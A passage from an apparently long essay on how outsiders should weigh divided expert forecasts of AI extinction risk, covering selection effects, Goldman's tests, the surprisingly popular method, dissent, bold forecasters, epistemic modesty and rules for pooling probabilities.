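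Field also found that the most concerned respondents were slightly less familiar with machine-learning concepts such as Markov random fields. A sceptic who is told that scepticism comes from not knowing the safety literature could therefore answer that worry comes from not knowing enough machine learning. Both explanations rely on the same kind of correlation, so it would be inconsistent to accept one on this evidence and dismiss the other. In the much larger ESPAI, people who had thought little about the social effects of smarter-than-human machines gave the same median risk as everyone else, which fits neither explanation well.

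Field also ran a small experiment that tested more directly whether knowledge causes concern. Software randomly assigned each respondent one of four short texts: a piece by the AI researcher Stuart Russell, Bill Joy's older warning about technology in general, a vivid scenario by Leopold Aschenbrenner, or, for comparison, a magazine article that did not mention existential risk. Concern rose slightly after the reading, but not by enough to rule out chance. With about 22 people per text and less than five minutes of reading, the experiment could easily have missed an effect that a long course would produce.

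A better experiment would randomly assign several hundred researchers to a paid course on either AI safety or another subject. A year later, it would compare the two groups, including those who dropped out. If knowledge causes concern, the AI safety group should end up more worried. Researchers could also follow young scientists from the beginning of their careers. If concern leads people to study safety, those who later specialise in it should already have been more worried than their classmates before they read the literature.

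Neither study would show that the concern is justified, since a persuasive but faulty argument could also increase concern. The course would have to include the best counterarguments. Even then, its graduates' opinions would be better evidence than those of today's specialists only because nobody would have selected the graduates for their sympathies.

### Selection into AI companies and into scepticism

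Staff at AI companies are also a selected group. Suppose that 200 out of 1,000 qualified researchers expect AI to transform the world soon, and that 10% of them take a job at a leading AI company, compared with 2% of the other 800. The company then employs 20 researchers who expect this and 16 who don't, so most of its researchers hold a view that only a fifth of the profession shares.

Some people who fear an AI catastrophe refuse to build the technology or resign, which leaves the remaining staff less worried on average. Others join because they want to make it safer, which has the opposite effect. In Field's survey, people in industry were slightly more inclined than academics to call the risks overstated, but the survey included only about 14 people from industry. Company employees may also know about unreleased systems, so their opinions on the next year or two deserve some weight regardless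 of why they joined, but that knowledge is much less useful for judging whether humanity will survive the next century.

Sceptics select themselves too. Someone who finds the case for danger silly after one article is unlikely to read ten more, but may read ten essays by critics of AI hype. The three-round model then applies in reverse, and most of the people who know the critics' arguments best will agree with them. A sceptic who becomes convinced of the danger also stops being counted as one, so the long-standing sceptics who have heard the arguments for it are the ones who weren't persuaded.

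The tournaments that identified superforecasters may have favoured people who expect little to change. Many forecasting questions ask whether something dramatic will happen within a year, and usually it doesn't, so these people score well and some of them become superforecasters. Their caution works in ordinary times, but it could lead most superforecasters to make the same mistake if AI brings a sharp break with the past.

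## When does a minority of experts deserve more weight than its numbers?

If eight of ten experts reject a claim, an outsider who knows nothing else should normally side with the eight. Suppose the experts judge independently and each is right 60% of the time. Each opinion then has a likelihood ratio of 60/40, or 1.5. The two who accept the claim cancel out two of the eight, and the remaining six give a ratio of 1.5^6, or about 11, against it.

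A minority deserves more weight if its members are better judges. If two of ten experts accept a claim and are each right 90% of the time, each of their opinions multiplies the odds in its favour by 9, and together they multiply them by 81. If the eight who reject it are each right 60% of the time, their opinions together divide the odds by 1.5^8, or about 26, so the combined evidence favours the minority by about 3 to 1. This takes a large difference in skill, since the two would have to be right about 84% of the time to balance the eight. A minority can also deserve extra weight because members of the majority copied one another or share a bias. In either case, an outsider needs evidence about the experts themselves, which the appeal of the minority's conclusion doesn't provide.

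### Goldman's tests

Goldman lists five kinds of evidence that could help a novice choose between rival experts: their arguments, the number of other experts who agree with each, appraisals by third parties (including credentials), their interests and biases, and their track records.

A novice often can't judge an expert's argument directly, because it's hard to tell whether the premises are true or how strongly they support the conclusion. Goldman suggests that if Anna rebuts every point Ben makes, and Ben never rebuts hers, Anna probably knows more about the subject, even if the novice can't judge the rebuttals. He warns that quick, smooth answers may only show practice at debating. On whether AI will cause human extinction, neither camp has clearly lost in this way. After the 2023 adversarial collaboration, both sides could list much the same arguments.

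Goldman doesn't think novices should always side with the larger group. If creationists outnumbered evolutionary scientists, he would not advise a novice to believe the creationists, because he assumes that creationists depend more on their leaders' opinions than the scientists do.

Credentials don't help much in choosing between the camps on AI, since Yann LeCun and Yoshua Bengio are in opposing camps and both have excellent ones. A doctorate in machine learning also certifies knowledge of how AI systems work, and no degree certifies skill at predicting how those systems will affect civilisation.

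To show how interests can bias experts, Goldman cites a 1999 study of research on new cancer drugs. It found that 38% of studies funded by nonprofit organisations reached unfavourable conclusions, compared with only 5% of those funded by drug companies. An outsider could reasonably discount an AI company's forecasts about its own products for the same reason. But when the forecasts are about extinction, people on both sides have something to gain. AI companies want customers and regulators to trust their products, while safety organisations rely on worried donors.

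Goldman thinks track records may be the novice's best evidence. Most people today can't work out whether there will be a solar eclipse in Santa Fe on a given day in 2130, but anyone there on the day will be able to see whether an astronomer's prediction was right. Novices can therefore confirm that somebody has expertise they lack. This works for forecasts of AI capabilities, on which XPT's experts have so far done better than its superforecasters, but not for forecasts of extinction. Nobody will be left to check a forecast of extinction if it comes true, and if it is false, nobody can be sure until the deadline has passed.

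*No Trespassing! Abandoning the Novice/Expert Problem*, a 2024 article, argues that philosophers should give up on Goldman's problem. That seems too pessimistic for questions that events will settle within a few years. But on extinction, an outsider who applies all five tests will still not know which camp to trust.

### The surprisingly popular answer

Most people say yes when asked whether Philadelphia is the capital of Pennsylvania, but the capital is Harrisburg. *A solution to the single-question crowd wisdom problem* (Prelec, Seung and McCoy, 2017) uses this question to show how an outsider could discover that a minority is right without knowing anything about its members.

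In the "surprisingly popular" method, people answer a question and also predict how others will answer. The method selects the answer that more people give than the group predicted, even if most people gave a different one. When the question is what the capital of Pennsylvania is, people who know it is Harrisburg usually realise that many others don't, so they expect to be in the minority. People who believe it is Philadelphia don't realise they are wrong, so they expect nearly everybody to agree with them.

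Prelec and colleagues explain the mathematics with two possible worlds. In a world where Philadelphia is the capital, 90% of people would say yes. In a world where it isn't, 60% would still say yes, because it is a large and famous city. Everyone knows these two figures but not which world they live in. Suppose they start by considering both worlds equally likely and then treat their own answer as evidence:

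- Someone who says yes should believe that Philadelphia is the capital with probability 90/(90 + 60), or 60%, and so predict that 0.6 × 90% + 0.4 × 60% = 78% of people will say yes.
- Someone who says no should believe it with probability 10/(10 + 40), or 20%, and so predict 0.2 × 90% + 0.8 × 60% = 66%.

In the real world, 60% say yes and 40% say no, so the average prediction for yes is 0.6 × 78% + 0.4 × 66%, or about 73%. "Yes" gets 13 percentage points less than predicted and "no" gets 13 points more, so "no" wins with 40% of the votes. If Philadelphia were the capital, 90% would say yes, compared with an average prediction of 77%, and "yes" would win.

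Giving more weight to confident people would not achieve the same result. Prelec and colleagues constructed two yes-or-no questions with opposite correct answers. On both, perfectly rational people would split two to one in favour of yes, with the same levels of confidence. Any method that used only votes and confidence would therefore give the same answer to both questions and get one wrong.

They tested the method on 490 questions about state capitals, general knowledge, photographs of skin lesions and the prices of modern artworks. It made 21.3% fewer errors than a majority vote. On the 290 questions where participants also reported their confidence, it made 24.2% fewer errors than a vote weighted by confidence. The improvement over a majority vote was largest for state capitals, with 48% fewer errors, but was only 14% for general knowledge.

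The artworks are the most interesting case for AI forecasts. Art professionals knew that expensive pieces are rare, so they tended to guess low prices for unfamiliar works. That was sensible for each of them, but a majority vote counted the same background knowledge once for every voter. For a work worth $100,000, the average professional had a 30% chance of placing it above $30,000, while the majority of the panel did so only 10% of the time. The surprisingly popular method in effect lowered the share of votes needed for a high price from 50% to about 25%. Forecasters similarly all know that most predictions of upheaval fail. If each of them allows for this before voting, the group may be too slow to recognise a real upheaval.

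The method is hard to apply to AI extinction. John McCoy and Dražen Prelec explain in *A statistical model for aggregating judgments by incorporating peer predictions* (2017) that finding the right answer requires knowing how people would have voted in every other possible world, which the method infers from people's predictions. Most Americans have a fair idea of what their neighbours know about state capitals, but nobody knows what share of AI researchers would be alarmed if AI were safe, which is the q0 missing from the earlier calculations. Researchers might base their predictions on the news instead. If journalists quote alarmed experts too often, researchers will all predict too much alarm, and reassurance will be surprisingly popular whether or not AI is safe.

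Some participants could also have known the answers to the 2017 questions, for instance from having seen Harrisburg on a map, but no AI researcher can yet know what will happen by 2100. Prelec and colleagues point out that their method does not need a verifiable answer, so people can use it for disputes in history or law. They guarantee only that ideal respondents would arrive at the best answer given the available evidence, which may be misleading. For forecasts, they suggest asking whether an event is more likely than not "given current evidence". Nearly everyone would say no if asked this about extinction, including the typical concerned participant in the adversarial collaboration, who put the risk of existential catastrophe at 20%. It would be more useful to ask whether the risk is above, say, 5%, but even then the method could at best reveal what the evidence supports.

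### Dissent as a sign that experts think for themselves

A minority can matter even if it is wrong, because its dissent is evidence about how the majority formed its opinion. In *Consensus versus Unanimity*, the philosopher Finnur Dellsén argues that outsiders should often trust a theory more when a few experts reject it than when none do. If every expert agrees, one possible explanation is that most of them simply adopted the majority's opinion. A few dissenters make this explanation less likely. Conformity may help explain the acceptance of "N-rays", which do not exist. In the early twentieth century, the eminent French physicist René Blondlot announced their discovery, several other French physicists reported seeing them, and the theory became widely accepted in France.

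Dellsén illustrates the argument with an outsider who knows that at least 51 of 100 experts accept a theory. The outsider thinks there is a 1% chance of groupthink, in which nearly all of the other 49 copy the majority. Otherwise, each of the 49 decides independently, with a 90% chance of accepting the theory if it is true and a 10% chance if it is false. The theory then gets the most support when 95 of the 100 experts accept it. If all 100 do, the support is about as strong as if only 86 did.

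This happens because independent experts would rarely be unanimous even about a true theory. The chance that all 49 accept it is 0.9^49, or about 0.6%, whereas the chance that exactly 44 do is about 18%. Suppose that groupthink produces 100 acceptances 20% of the time and exactly 95 acceptances 2% of the time, whether or not the theory is true. The chance that independent experts would agree so widely on a false theory is negligible, so the likelihood ratios are:

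all 100 accept: (0.01 × 20% + 0.99 × 0.57%) / (0.01 × 20%) ≈ 4

95 accept: (0.01 × 2% + 0.99 × 18.5%) / (0.01 × 2%) ≈ 900

These figures depend heavily on the assumptions. Dellsén says the argument does not apply where experts are very unlikely to be mistaken, as on whether the Earth is round. The argument also supports the majority's theory rather than the dissenters' alternative, so it gives outsiders no reason to join the minority.

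AI experts are nowhere near a 95% consensus on extinction, so Dellsén's argument matters more for small groups within the field. If everyone at a safety organisation estimated a high risk, or everyone at an AI company estimated a low one, outsiders should wonder whether people there had felt free to disagree. A few dissenters would make the majority's opinion more credible.

### Why a healthy field has minorities anyway

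Dissent is weaker evidence of independent judgment if a field rewards people for dissenting. In "The Division of Cognitive Labor" (1990), the philosopher Philip Kitcher argued that a scientific community does better if some members pursue unlikely ideas, because the leading idea may be wrong. Scientists who want credit for discoveries have a reason to pursue unlikely ideas even if they all agree on which idea is most promising.

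In a simplified version of Kitcher's model, 100 researchers can choose between two approaches to a problem. Everyone agrees that approach A has an 80% chance of being right and approach B a 20% chance. Those who choose the right one will share a prize equally. If all 100 choose A, each can expect 0.8% of the prize, while anyone who switches to B can expect 20%. Researchers will therefore keep switching until 80 are working on A and 20 on B, when each can expect 1%. The 20 working on B still think it is probably wrong.

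An outsider who mistook these 20 researchers for believers in approach B would see a disagreement that doesn't exist. Their number matches the 20% chance everybody gave B from the start. It would be the same whether B was right or wrong, so it adds no evidence. Likewise, a researcher can spend a career trying to prevent an AI catastrophe while thinking it unlikely, and another can develop an alternative to today's AI systems without being sure the current approach will fail. An outsider has to ask such people for their probabilities to learn what they believe.

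### What does a bold success prove?

Experts who were right when nearly everyone else was wrong may not deserve extra weight. *Predicting the Next Big Thing* (2010), by the business-school professors Jerker Denrell and Christina Fang, shows that correctly predicting an extreme event can be a sign of poor judgment. They developed a mathematical model, ran two laboratory experiments and examined professional economists' forecasts in the Wall Street Journal. According to Warwick Business School's *Those experts heralded for beating the odds were just lucky*, these were quarterly forecasts of interest rates and inflation over three years. The economists who had big successes by going against the crowd were the worst forecasters in the long run. Denrell (2013), in *“Experts” Who Beat the Odds Are Probably Just Lucky*, adds that the most accurate were those who stayed closest to conventional wisdom.

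Fang explains in NYU Stern's *The Fallacy of the Perfect Crystal Ball* that people who overreact to signals are more likely to make extreme predictions. They are therefore also more likely to have made one when an extreme event occurs. Imagine 100 quarters, five of which bring an extreme event, and two kinds of forecaster:

| | Careful forecaster | Bold forecaster |
|---|---|---|
| Extreme events predicted | 1 of 5 | 3 of 5 |
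| Extreme events missed | 4 | 2 |
| False alarms | 1 | 27 |
| Total errors | 5 | 29 |

If the two kinds are equally common, 75% of the people who correctly predicted any particular extreme event will be bold forecasters. The next extreme prediction from someone who got that event right has about an 11% chance of being correct, compared with 12.5% for one from a forecaster chosen at random, so an outsider should trust it slightly less. Both figures are above the 5% base rate, so even bold forecasters' extreme predictions contain some information.

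Denrell and Fang's result is a reason to be cautious about the few people who foresaw how fast AI would improve in 2025 and 2026. Todd mentions Eric Schmidt, the former head of Google, as one of the few who predicted the progress in mathematics. Schmidt made the prediction in July 2025, and the AI critic Gary Marcus called it "pure fantasy". Marcus was wrong, but one success doesn't show whether Schmidt is a good judge of AI or usually expects dramatic progress.

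The comparison with economists is imperfect because interest rates and inflation often return to normal, so conventional forecasts of them tend to do well. AI progress exceeded most forecasts on many measures for well over a year, so conventional wisdom was a poor guide. Some of the bold forecasters had probably noticed a faster trend that others dismissed. *AI 2027* is also much better evidence of skill than one famous success, because it made many specific predictions and its team later graded them, including those that had been too high. Even a forecast bolder than most can be too low. Todd forecast that AI would score 32% on FrontierMath by the end of 2026, which was higher than most LEAP panelists expected, but the score had reached 94% by September.

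Outsiders can also misjudge forecasters because of which events they remember. *Forecaster's Dilemma* (2015) points out that if people check forecasts only after a catastrophe, always predicting catastrophe becomes a worthwhile strategy. Suppose disasters follow 10 of 100 warning signs, and a calibrated forecaster gives a 10% chance of disaster after each sign while an alarmist gives 90%. On the ten disasters alone, the alarmist has a Brier score of 0.01 and the calibrated forecaster 0.81, where lower is better. On all 100 cases, the alarmist scores 0.73 and the calibrated forecaster 0.09. *Preventing the Forecaster's Evaluation Dilemma* (2023) warns that forecasters who know people will judge them this way have an incentive to exaggerate.

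Anyone who looks back only at AI's most surprising achievements will make the same mistake. AI's solution of a Millennium Prize problem makes everyone who always expected faster progress look better, including people who wrongly expected AI to write 90% of code by 2025 or to have transformed the economy by now.

### What record would show skill?

A convincing record would contain probabilities that the forecaster published in advance, on questions that somebody else had chosen, with every miss included. Suppose a bold forecaster gives each event in a series a 30% chance, and most experts give each one 10%. Each event that happens multiplies the odds in favour of the bold forecaster by 3 (30/10), and each one that doesn't happen multiplies them by about 0.78 (70/90), so five misses are enough to cancel out one hit.

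If six of 20 such events happen, the combined ratio is 3^6 × 0.78^14, or about 22 to 1 in favour of the bold forecaster. If only two happen, it is about 10 to 1 in favour of the other experts, although the bold forecaster could still point to two successes that hardly anyone else expected. These ratios assume that the events are independent. Twenty AI benchmarks that all rise because of the same improvement in models would be much weaker evidence than 20 unrelated questions.

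The forecaster should also beat a simple rule, such as extending the current trend, and should sometimes be right to expect less than other people do. Someone who correctly predicted both high benchmark scores in 2025 and little effect on employment would have shown more judgment than someone who predicted rapid change in both. Even an excellent record on these subjects would be weak evidence about extinction, because accuracy on XPT's settled questions was almost uncorrelated with estimates of long-term risk.

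### Should outsiders side with a minority whose arguments convince them?

Someone who reads both sides of the dispute may decide that a minority has the better arguments. Lewis (2017), in *In defence of epistemic modesty*, says they should give this impression very little weight. He thinks people should base their beliefs on the views of everyone at least as well placed to judge, and give their own view no more weight than that of one other equally good judge.

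Lewis argues from symmetry. In his example, Adam and Beatrice are equally good at recognising trees and have told each other everything they noticed about a particular tree. Adam is 80% sure that it is an oak and Beatrice is 40% sure. An onlooker who knows nothing about trees should settle on 60%, because they have no reason to favour either estimate. Adam also knows that Beatrice is as good a judge as he is, so he has no better reason than the onlooker to favour his own. He can't appeal to the shape of the leaves, because his 80% already takes it into account.

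The same reasoning applies to an amateur who spends a few months studying a question on which experts disagree and then joins one side. To everyone else, this is one more opinion from somebody less qualified than the people already arguing, and Lewis thinks the amateur should see it that way too. He is especially suspicious of people who believe they have found a decisive argument that the experts already know and don't find decisive.

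In *Is it Rational to Reject Expert Consensus?*, the philosopher Bryan Frances reaches a similar conclusion about philosophers who keep a view despite knowing that specialists reject it by at least four to one. He lists the explanations they might give: they have conclusive evidence, the very best specialists agree with them, the apparent opponents don't really disagree, the field is biased, or they are better judges than their opponents. Any of these could be true, but Frances thinks that many such beliefs are irrational. People who claim to have evidence that others lack should also ask whether they are missing evidence themselves.

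People on both sides of the AI debate use some of these explanations. Those who fear extinction can say that most machine-learning researchers have never studied the arguments, and Field's survey gives that claim some support. Sceptics can say that the people who study the arguments are those who already found them plausible. Each explanation is a reason to give the other side's numbers less weight, but neither shows that the person offering it is right.

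A good objection to Lewis's position is that outsiders must decide who the experts are before deferring to them, and this can require judging the subject itself. Lewis gives the example of someone in the early 1940s who wonders whether bombs vastly more powerful than existing ones are possible. Specialists in explosives would probably have said no, and physicists on the Manhattan Project would have said yes. The physicists were right, but an outsider could have known to ask them only after realising that the question was about atomic nuclei rather than chemistry. Someone who wonders about AI extinction must similarly choose between machine-learning researchers, safety researchers and superforecasters, and the choice can change the answer more than tenfold. Lewis admits that deference works less well in such cases, though he thinks it often still helps.

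People who wait for most experts to accept a new argument will also be late whenever it is right, and AI can change a great deal in a year. Anyone who adopted the median ESPAI forecast for a famous mathematical problem in December 2024 was wrong by 28 years. Lewis replies that deference only has to work better than relying on one's own judgment. Those who do so gain when a maverick is right, but he thinks mavericks are wrong more often. He compares even the most admired contrarians to venture capitalists, whose bets succeed more often than chance but still usually fail.

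Lewis's most useful suggestion is that people who think the experts have overlooked an argument should show it to them and see how many change their minds. The adversarial collaboration was close to such a test, and neither side changed its estimates much. People who find either side's case overwhelming should therefore be less sure that it is. The test isn't decisive, because stubborn people may resist good arguments, but anyone who dismisses the result for that reason has to explain why only their opponents were stubborn.

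Reading the arguments is still worthwhile for an outsider. Lewis's rule for a divided field is to have little confidence in any answer, which allows a modest shift towards the side with the better case, but not adopting Yudkowsky's near-certainty or LeCun's dismissal after reading one book.

But if everyone deferred, nobody would produce the independent judgments that make deference useful. In another of Lewis's examples, Adam privately gives a claim a probability of 80%, while Beatrice and Charlie each privately give it 40%. Beatrice hears Adam's figure and moves to 60%. Charlie then averages Adam's 80%, Beatrice's 60% and his own 40%, and also arrives at 60%. An outsider who averages their stated figures (80%, 60% and 60%) gets 67%, although their private judgments average only 53%. Lewis therefore recommends keeping two numbers, a personal impression of the evidence and an overall belief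 that takes other people's views into account. He thinks the first is usually more helpful to publish. AI surveys would be easier to interpret if they asked for both.

This distinction also lets people defend a minority view without being overconfident. The economist Scott Sumner, whom Lewis quotes, regards himself as a "worker ant" who helps economics by reaching his own conclusions about economic models. But he thinks that if he became dictator, he should adopt the policy most economists favour.

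### Acting on a view that is probably wrong

Sumner's rule can be misleading when one possible outcome is much worse than the others. A town might accept its engineers' estimate that the chance of a flood this decade is only 5%. If a flood would cost $100 million and a wall that prevented it would cost $2 million, the wall would prevent $5 million of damage on average, so the town should build it even though the flood probably won't come. The wall is worth its price whenever the chance of a flood is above 2%.

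A minority view can govern a decision in the same way. Suppose an outsider gives 5% credence to a group that puts the risk of an AI catastrophe at 20%, and 95% credence to a group that puts it at 0.1%. The overall risk is:

0.05 × 20% + 0.95 × 0.1% ≈ 1.1%

More than nine-tenths of that risk comes from a view the outsider thinks is almost certainly mistaken. If a precaution is worth taking at a 1% risk but not at 0.1%, the decision would depend entirely on how much credence the minority deserves, and reducing that credence from 5% to 0.5% could reverse it. High stakes make the minority's opinion more important, but they are no reason to think it more likely to be true.

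The argument also applies to the unlikely dangers of halting AI. Someone might give a 5% chance to the view that a halt would delay cures for millions of people or let a reckless government take the lead. A decision-maker who ignores those losses and counts only the minority view that sounds most frightening may choose a precaution that does more harm than good.

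## How should the forecasts of a divided field be combined?

The outsider who gave 5% credence to a risk of 20% and 95% to a risk of 0.1% took a weighted average to get an overall risk of about 1.1%. Another standard rule gives 0.13% with the same opinions and weights, so the choice of rule may change a decision that depends on whether the risk is above 1%.

An aggregate is a single forecast computed from many. The rule used to compute it matters a lot when a field is split evenly between views as far apart as those in the 2023 adversarial collaboration, where the median forecast was 0.12% among the sceptics and 20% in the concerned group.

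### What the main rules give

The arithmetic mean is the ordinary average. For n forecasts with probabilities p1 to pn:

mean = (p1 + p2 + … + pn) / n

For the two equal camps, this is about 10%.

If the two camps are exactly equal in size, there is no middle forecast, so any value from 0.12% to 20% can serve as the median. Software usually reports the midpoint, again about 10%, but one more sceptic would lower the median to 0.12%, and one more concerned forecaster would raise it to 20%.

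The geometric mean of odds starts by converting each probability into odds, o. The analyst multiplies the odds together, takes the nth root and converts the result back into a probability:

pooled odds = (o1 × o2 × … × on)^(1/n)

The sceptics' odds are 1 to 832 and the concerned camp's are 1 to 4. Their product is about 1 to 3,330, and the square root of that product is about 1 to 58, or a probability of 1.7%.

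Extremising pushes an aggregate further from 50%, usually by raising the pooled odds to a power d that is greater than 1:

extremised odds = (pooled odds)^d

| Rule | Combined risk for two equal camps |
|---|---|
| Arithmetic mean of probabilities | 10% |
| Median | anything from 0.12% to 20% |
| Geometric mean of odds | 1.7% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with d = 1.5 | 0.23% |
| Geometric mean of odds, extremised with d = 2 | 0.03% |

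The last figure is lower than the sceptics' own estimate.

Surveying more experts would not remove these differences. The arithmetic mean has a standard error of about one percentage point in a random sample of 100 people from this field, and about a tenth of a point in a sample of 10,000. The larger sample improves precision by less than one point, while switching from the arithmetic mean to the geometric mean of odds changes the answer by more than eight points. For the arithmetic mean to fall to 1.7%, the concerned camp would have to shrink from half the field to 8% of it.

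For any two forecasts, the arithmetic mean, the geometric mean of odds and the product of the odds all exceed 50% exactly when the two probabilities add up to more than 100%, as Tammet, Järv and Draheim (2026) prove in *Every pooling rule has its world*. A test that only counts how often an aggregate is on the right side of 50% therefore can't distinguish between these rules. But a government might reasonably act on a risk of extinction far below 50%, and the rules give different probabilities in that range.

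### When the arithmetic mean is right

Tammet and colleagues argue that the right rule depends on what the forecasts represent and how their sources are related. The arithmetic mean is exactly right when only one of several alternatives applies and nobody knows which. In their example, a claim about "Cambridge" could refer to the city in England or the one in Massachusetts, and it has a 30% chance of being true of one and an 80% chance of being true of the other. If both readings are equally likely, the overall probability is 55%, the mean of the two. If one reading is more likely, it should get more weight.

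*Average probabilities, not log odds* considers someone who hears 10% from one expert and 1% from another, knows nothing about the subject and can't tell which expert to trust. The arithmetic mean is 5.5% and the geometric mean of odds is 3.2%. If one expert is right and the other is wrong, 5.5% is the correct answer.

The arithmetic mean's Brier score can never be worse than the average of the individual forecasters' scores, and *Agentic Forecasting with Structured Linguistic Beliefs* (2026) points out that the same is true of a logarithmic score. In that paper, an AI system made five forecasts for each question, and combining them through their odds did not consistently beat taking their arithmetic mean.

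However, differences between very small probabilities hardly affect the arithmetic mean. If the sceptics lowered their estimate from 0.12% to one in a million, the mean for the two camps would stay at about 10%, while the geometric mean of odds would fall from 1.7% to 0.05%. This insensitivity is a weakness only if the sceptics can tell such small risks apart, which Narayanan and Kapoor doubt. Careless answers can also raise the arithmetic mean substantially. In the earlier example, ten random answers in a hundred raised it from 1% to about 6%, but would typically raise the geometric mean of odds only to about 1.6%.

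### When to average the evidence instead

The geometric mean of odds has a different justification. The logarithm of the odds, or log-odds, measures the strength of evidence, because multiplying odds by a likelihood ratio is the same as adding its logarithm to the log-odds. If experts start from the same prior, then for each of them:

log-odds of the forecast = log-odds of the prior + strength of that expert's evidence

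The geometric mean of odds averages these log-odds. According to *Algorithmic Bayesian Epistemology* (2024), the result is the forecast of an imaginary expert whose evidence is as strong as the experts' average. This makes sense if the experts have all seen roughly the same evidence but some overrate its strength and others underrate it.

Taking the geometric mean of the odds also makes updating simple. Suppose both camps agree that a piece of news has a likelihood ratio of 10. The geometric mean of their odds is then multiplied by exactly 10, as it should be. The arithmetic mean of their probabilities rises from about 10% to only 36%, although multiplying the odds by 10 would take 10% to 53%. The news was more likely if the concerned camp was right, so the outsider should also raise that camp's weight from 50% to about 73%, which brings the weighted average to 53%. Anyone who averages the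 camps' probabilities must therefore keep revising the weights.

Forecasts very close to 0% or 100% can dominate the geometric mean of odds. If one inspector thinks a cable car has a 50% chance of falling today and another thinks the chance is one in a trillion, the geometric mean of odds gives about one in a million, which would be acceptable for many journeys. The arithmetic mean gives 25%, a risk most people would refuse. The second inspector might have been careless or dishonest, and even a small chance of that matters far more than the difference between one in a million and one in a trillion.

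Very low forecasts also depend most on wording. In the earlier experiment, college graduates' median forecast was 5% with one wording and 1 in 15 million with another. The average of these two medians is 2.5%, while the geometric mean of their odds is about 1 in 17,000. A method that treats tiny probabilities as precise, as the geometric mean does, will be very sensitive to how the question is worded.

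The two camps on AI risk seem more like the two readings of "Cambridge" than like two measurements of the same thing. They studied much the same material and still disagreed, because they held different views of how the world works. An average of their probabilities, weighted by how plausible each view is, therefore fits their dispute better than the geometric mean of odds, though not perfectly, because both camps could be wrong. The geometric mean of odds or the median may still be better within a camp, where people share a view of the world and differ partly by chance.

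### When to extremise

Neither mean is right when forecasters hold different evidence. Suppose the prior probability of rain is 50%, and two forecasters with separate instruments each arrive at 80%. Each must have seen evidence with a likelihood ratio of 4. If the two pieces of evidence are independent, their combined ratio is 16, and the right forecast is 94%. Both means would still give 80%. Extremising is a rough way to correct this.

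Tammet and colleagues cite forecasting tournaments in which extremising improved the scores. *Combining Probability Forecasts and Understanding Probability Extremizing through Information Diversity* (2015) gives a theoretical reason to expect this. It models forecasters who hold different information and studies an average very similar to the geometric mean of odds. In this model, pushing the average slightly away from 50% is more likely to improve it than to make it worse.

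The right value of d depends on how well the forecasters judge their own evidence. Tammet and colleagues show that if two forecasters have independent evidence, start from even odds and both exaggerate their log-odds by a factor k, d should be 2/k. With no exaggeration, d is 2, which multiplies the two forecasts' odds together. If both double their log-odds, d is 1, and the geometric mean of odds is correct. If they exaggerate by a factor of four, d is 0.5, and the aggregate should move towards 50%, which *Bayesian Ensembles of Binary-Event Forecasts* (2017) calls anti-extremising. For the two camps, a d of 0.5 gives 12% and a d of 2 gives 0.03%.

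Pushing away from 50% can also be a mistake. *Combining and Extremizing Real-Valued Forecasts* (2015) describes a region where it rains on 20% of days and the average forecast for tomorrow is 30%. The forecasters have evidence that rain is more likely than on a typical day, so the aggregate should move up, further from the 20% base rate, but the usual method would lower it by pushing it away from 50%. An analyst therefore needs to know the base rate as well as how far to push.

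Nobody knows the base rate for human extinction from AI. To see how much this matters, suppose that the two camps hold independent evidence and started from a common prior probability, π. Multiplying their odds would count the prior twice, so Tammet and colleagues divide it out once:

combined odds = o1 × o2 × (1 − π)/π

| Prior probability of catastrophe | Combined risk |
|---|---|
| 50% | 0.03% |
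| 1% | 2.9% |
| 0.1% | 23% |
| 0.01% | 75% |

If the prior was 0.1%, the sceptics' forecast of 0.12% means that they found almost no evidence in either direction, while the concerned camp found evidence with a likelihood ratio of about 250. Combining their evidence then gives a forecast slightly above the concerned camp's own. If the prior was 50%, both camps found strong evidence of safety, and their combined evidence is even stronger.

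In reality, the camps share much of their evidence, so none of these figures is a good estimate of the risk. Strong extremising would count the shared evidence many times. Extremising is better suited to questions where people know different things, such as whether several countries will ratify a treaty.

### Weighting experts by their record

Any of these rules can give some experts more weight than others. Roger Cooke's "classical model" sets the weights by testing the experts. It is a form of structured expert judgment, which Cooke (2007) describes as using transparent rules to treat expert judgments as scientific data in a formal decision.

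Experts first answer "seed" questions from their own field. The organisers know the answers or will soon learn them, but the experts don't know them when they respond. For each question, an expert gives a low, middle and high value, which they think have a 5%, 50% and 95% chance of being above the true value. If the expert is well calibrated, then over 20 questions about one true value should fall below the low value, nine between the low and middle values, nine between the middle and high values, and one above the high value.

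The calibration score is the probability that a calibrated expert would do at least this badly by chance. If s is the share of true values that fell in each of the four intervals, p is the share that should have done so, and N is the number of questions, the score is roughly the probability that a chi-square variable with three degrees of freedom exceeds:

2N × the sum of s × ln(s/p) over the four intervals

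An expert with counts of 2, 8, 8 and 2 scores about 0.62. An overconfident expert with counts of 6, 4, 4 and 6, whose ranges missed the truth 12 times out of 20, scores about one in 700,000. The model multiplies this score by a measure of how narrow the expert's ranges are, so that experts can't do well by giving uselessly wide ones. It can also drop anyone whose calibration is too poor. Even a thousand experts who made the same mistakes as the overconfident one would together have almost no influence on the combined forecast.

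Performance weighting is an attractive way to deal with errors shared across a large crowd. The superforecasters' success in the US intelligence tournament gives it some support, but the tournament's questions were about the near future. The method assumes that the seed questions used to score forecasters require the same skill as the question of interest.

For AI capabilities, organisers could use last year's benchmark scores or company revenues as seed questions. For extinction, seed questions would probably achieve little, because accuracy and estimates of long-term risk were only weakly related in XPT. Weighting forecasters this way could even make the combined estimate noisier, because it would rely on fewer people. Giving three-quarters of the weight to the concerned camp would raise the arithmetic mean to 15%, and giving three-quarters to the sceptics would lower it to 5%, but nobody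 has a test that could justify either choice.

### How the analysis moved ESPAI's date from 2047 to 2073

ESPAI's organisers had to make more choices to combine many people's forecasts of dates. They fitted a gamma distribution, which has two adjustable parameters, to each person's 2023 answers, and averaged the curves by taking the arithmetic mean of the probabilities for each year. *How should we analyse survey forecasts of AI timelines?* (Adamczewski, 2024) reanalyses the same answers using different methods.

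A curve with two parameters usually can't pass through three points, so the fitted curves sometimes misrepresented respondents' answers. One respondent gave a 90% chance that a milestone would arrive within 150 years, but the fitted curve implied 99.98%. Adamczewski used more flexible curves that matched all three answers exactly. This was probably an improvement, but it hardly changed the combined forecast, perhaps because most of the original curves had fitted reasonably well.

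The rule for combining the curves mattered much more. Averaging the years gives absurd results, because forecasts can't be earlier than the present but can be arbitrarily late. When respondents estimated how many years it would take to reach a 50% chance that machines could do every occupation, the median answer was 70 years and the mean was 784,000.

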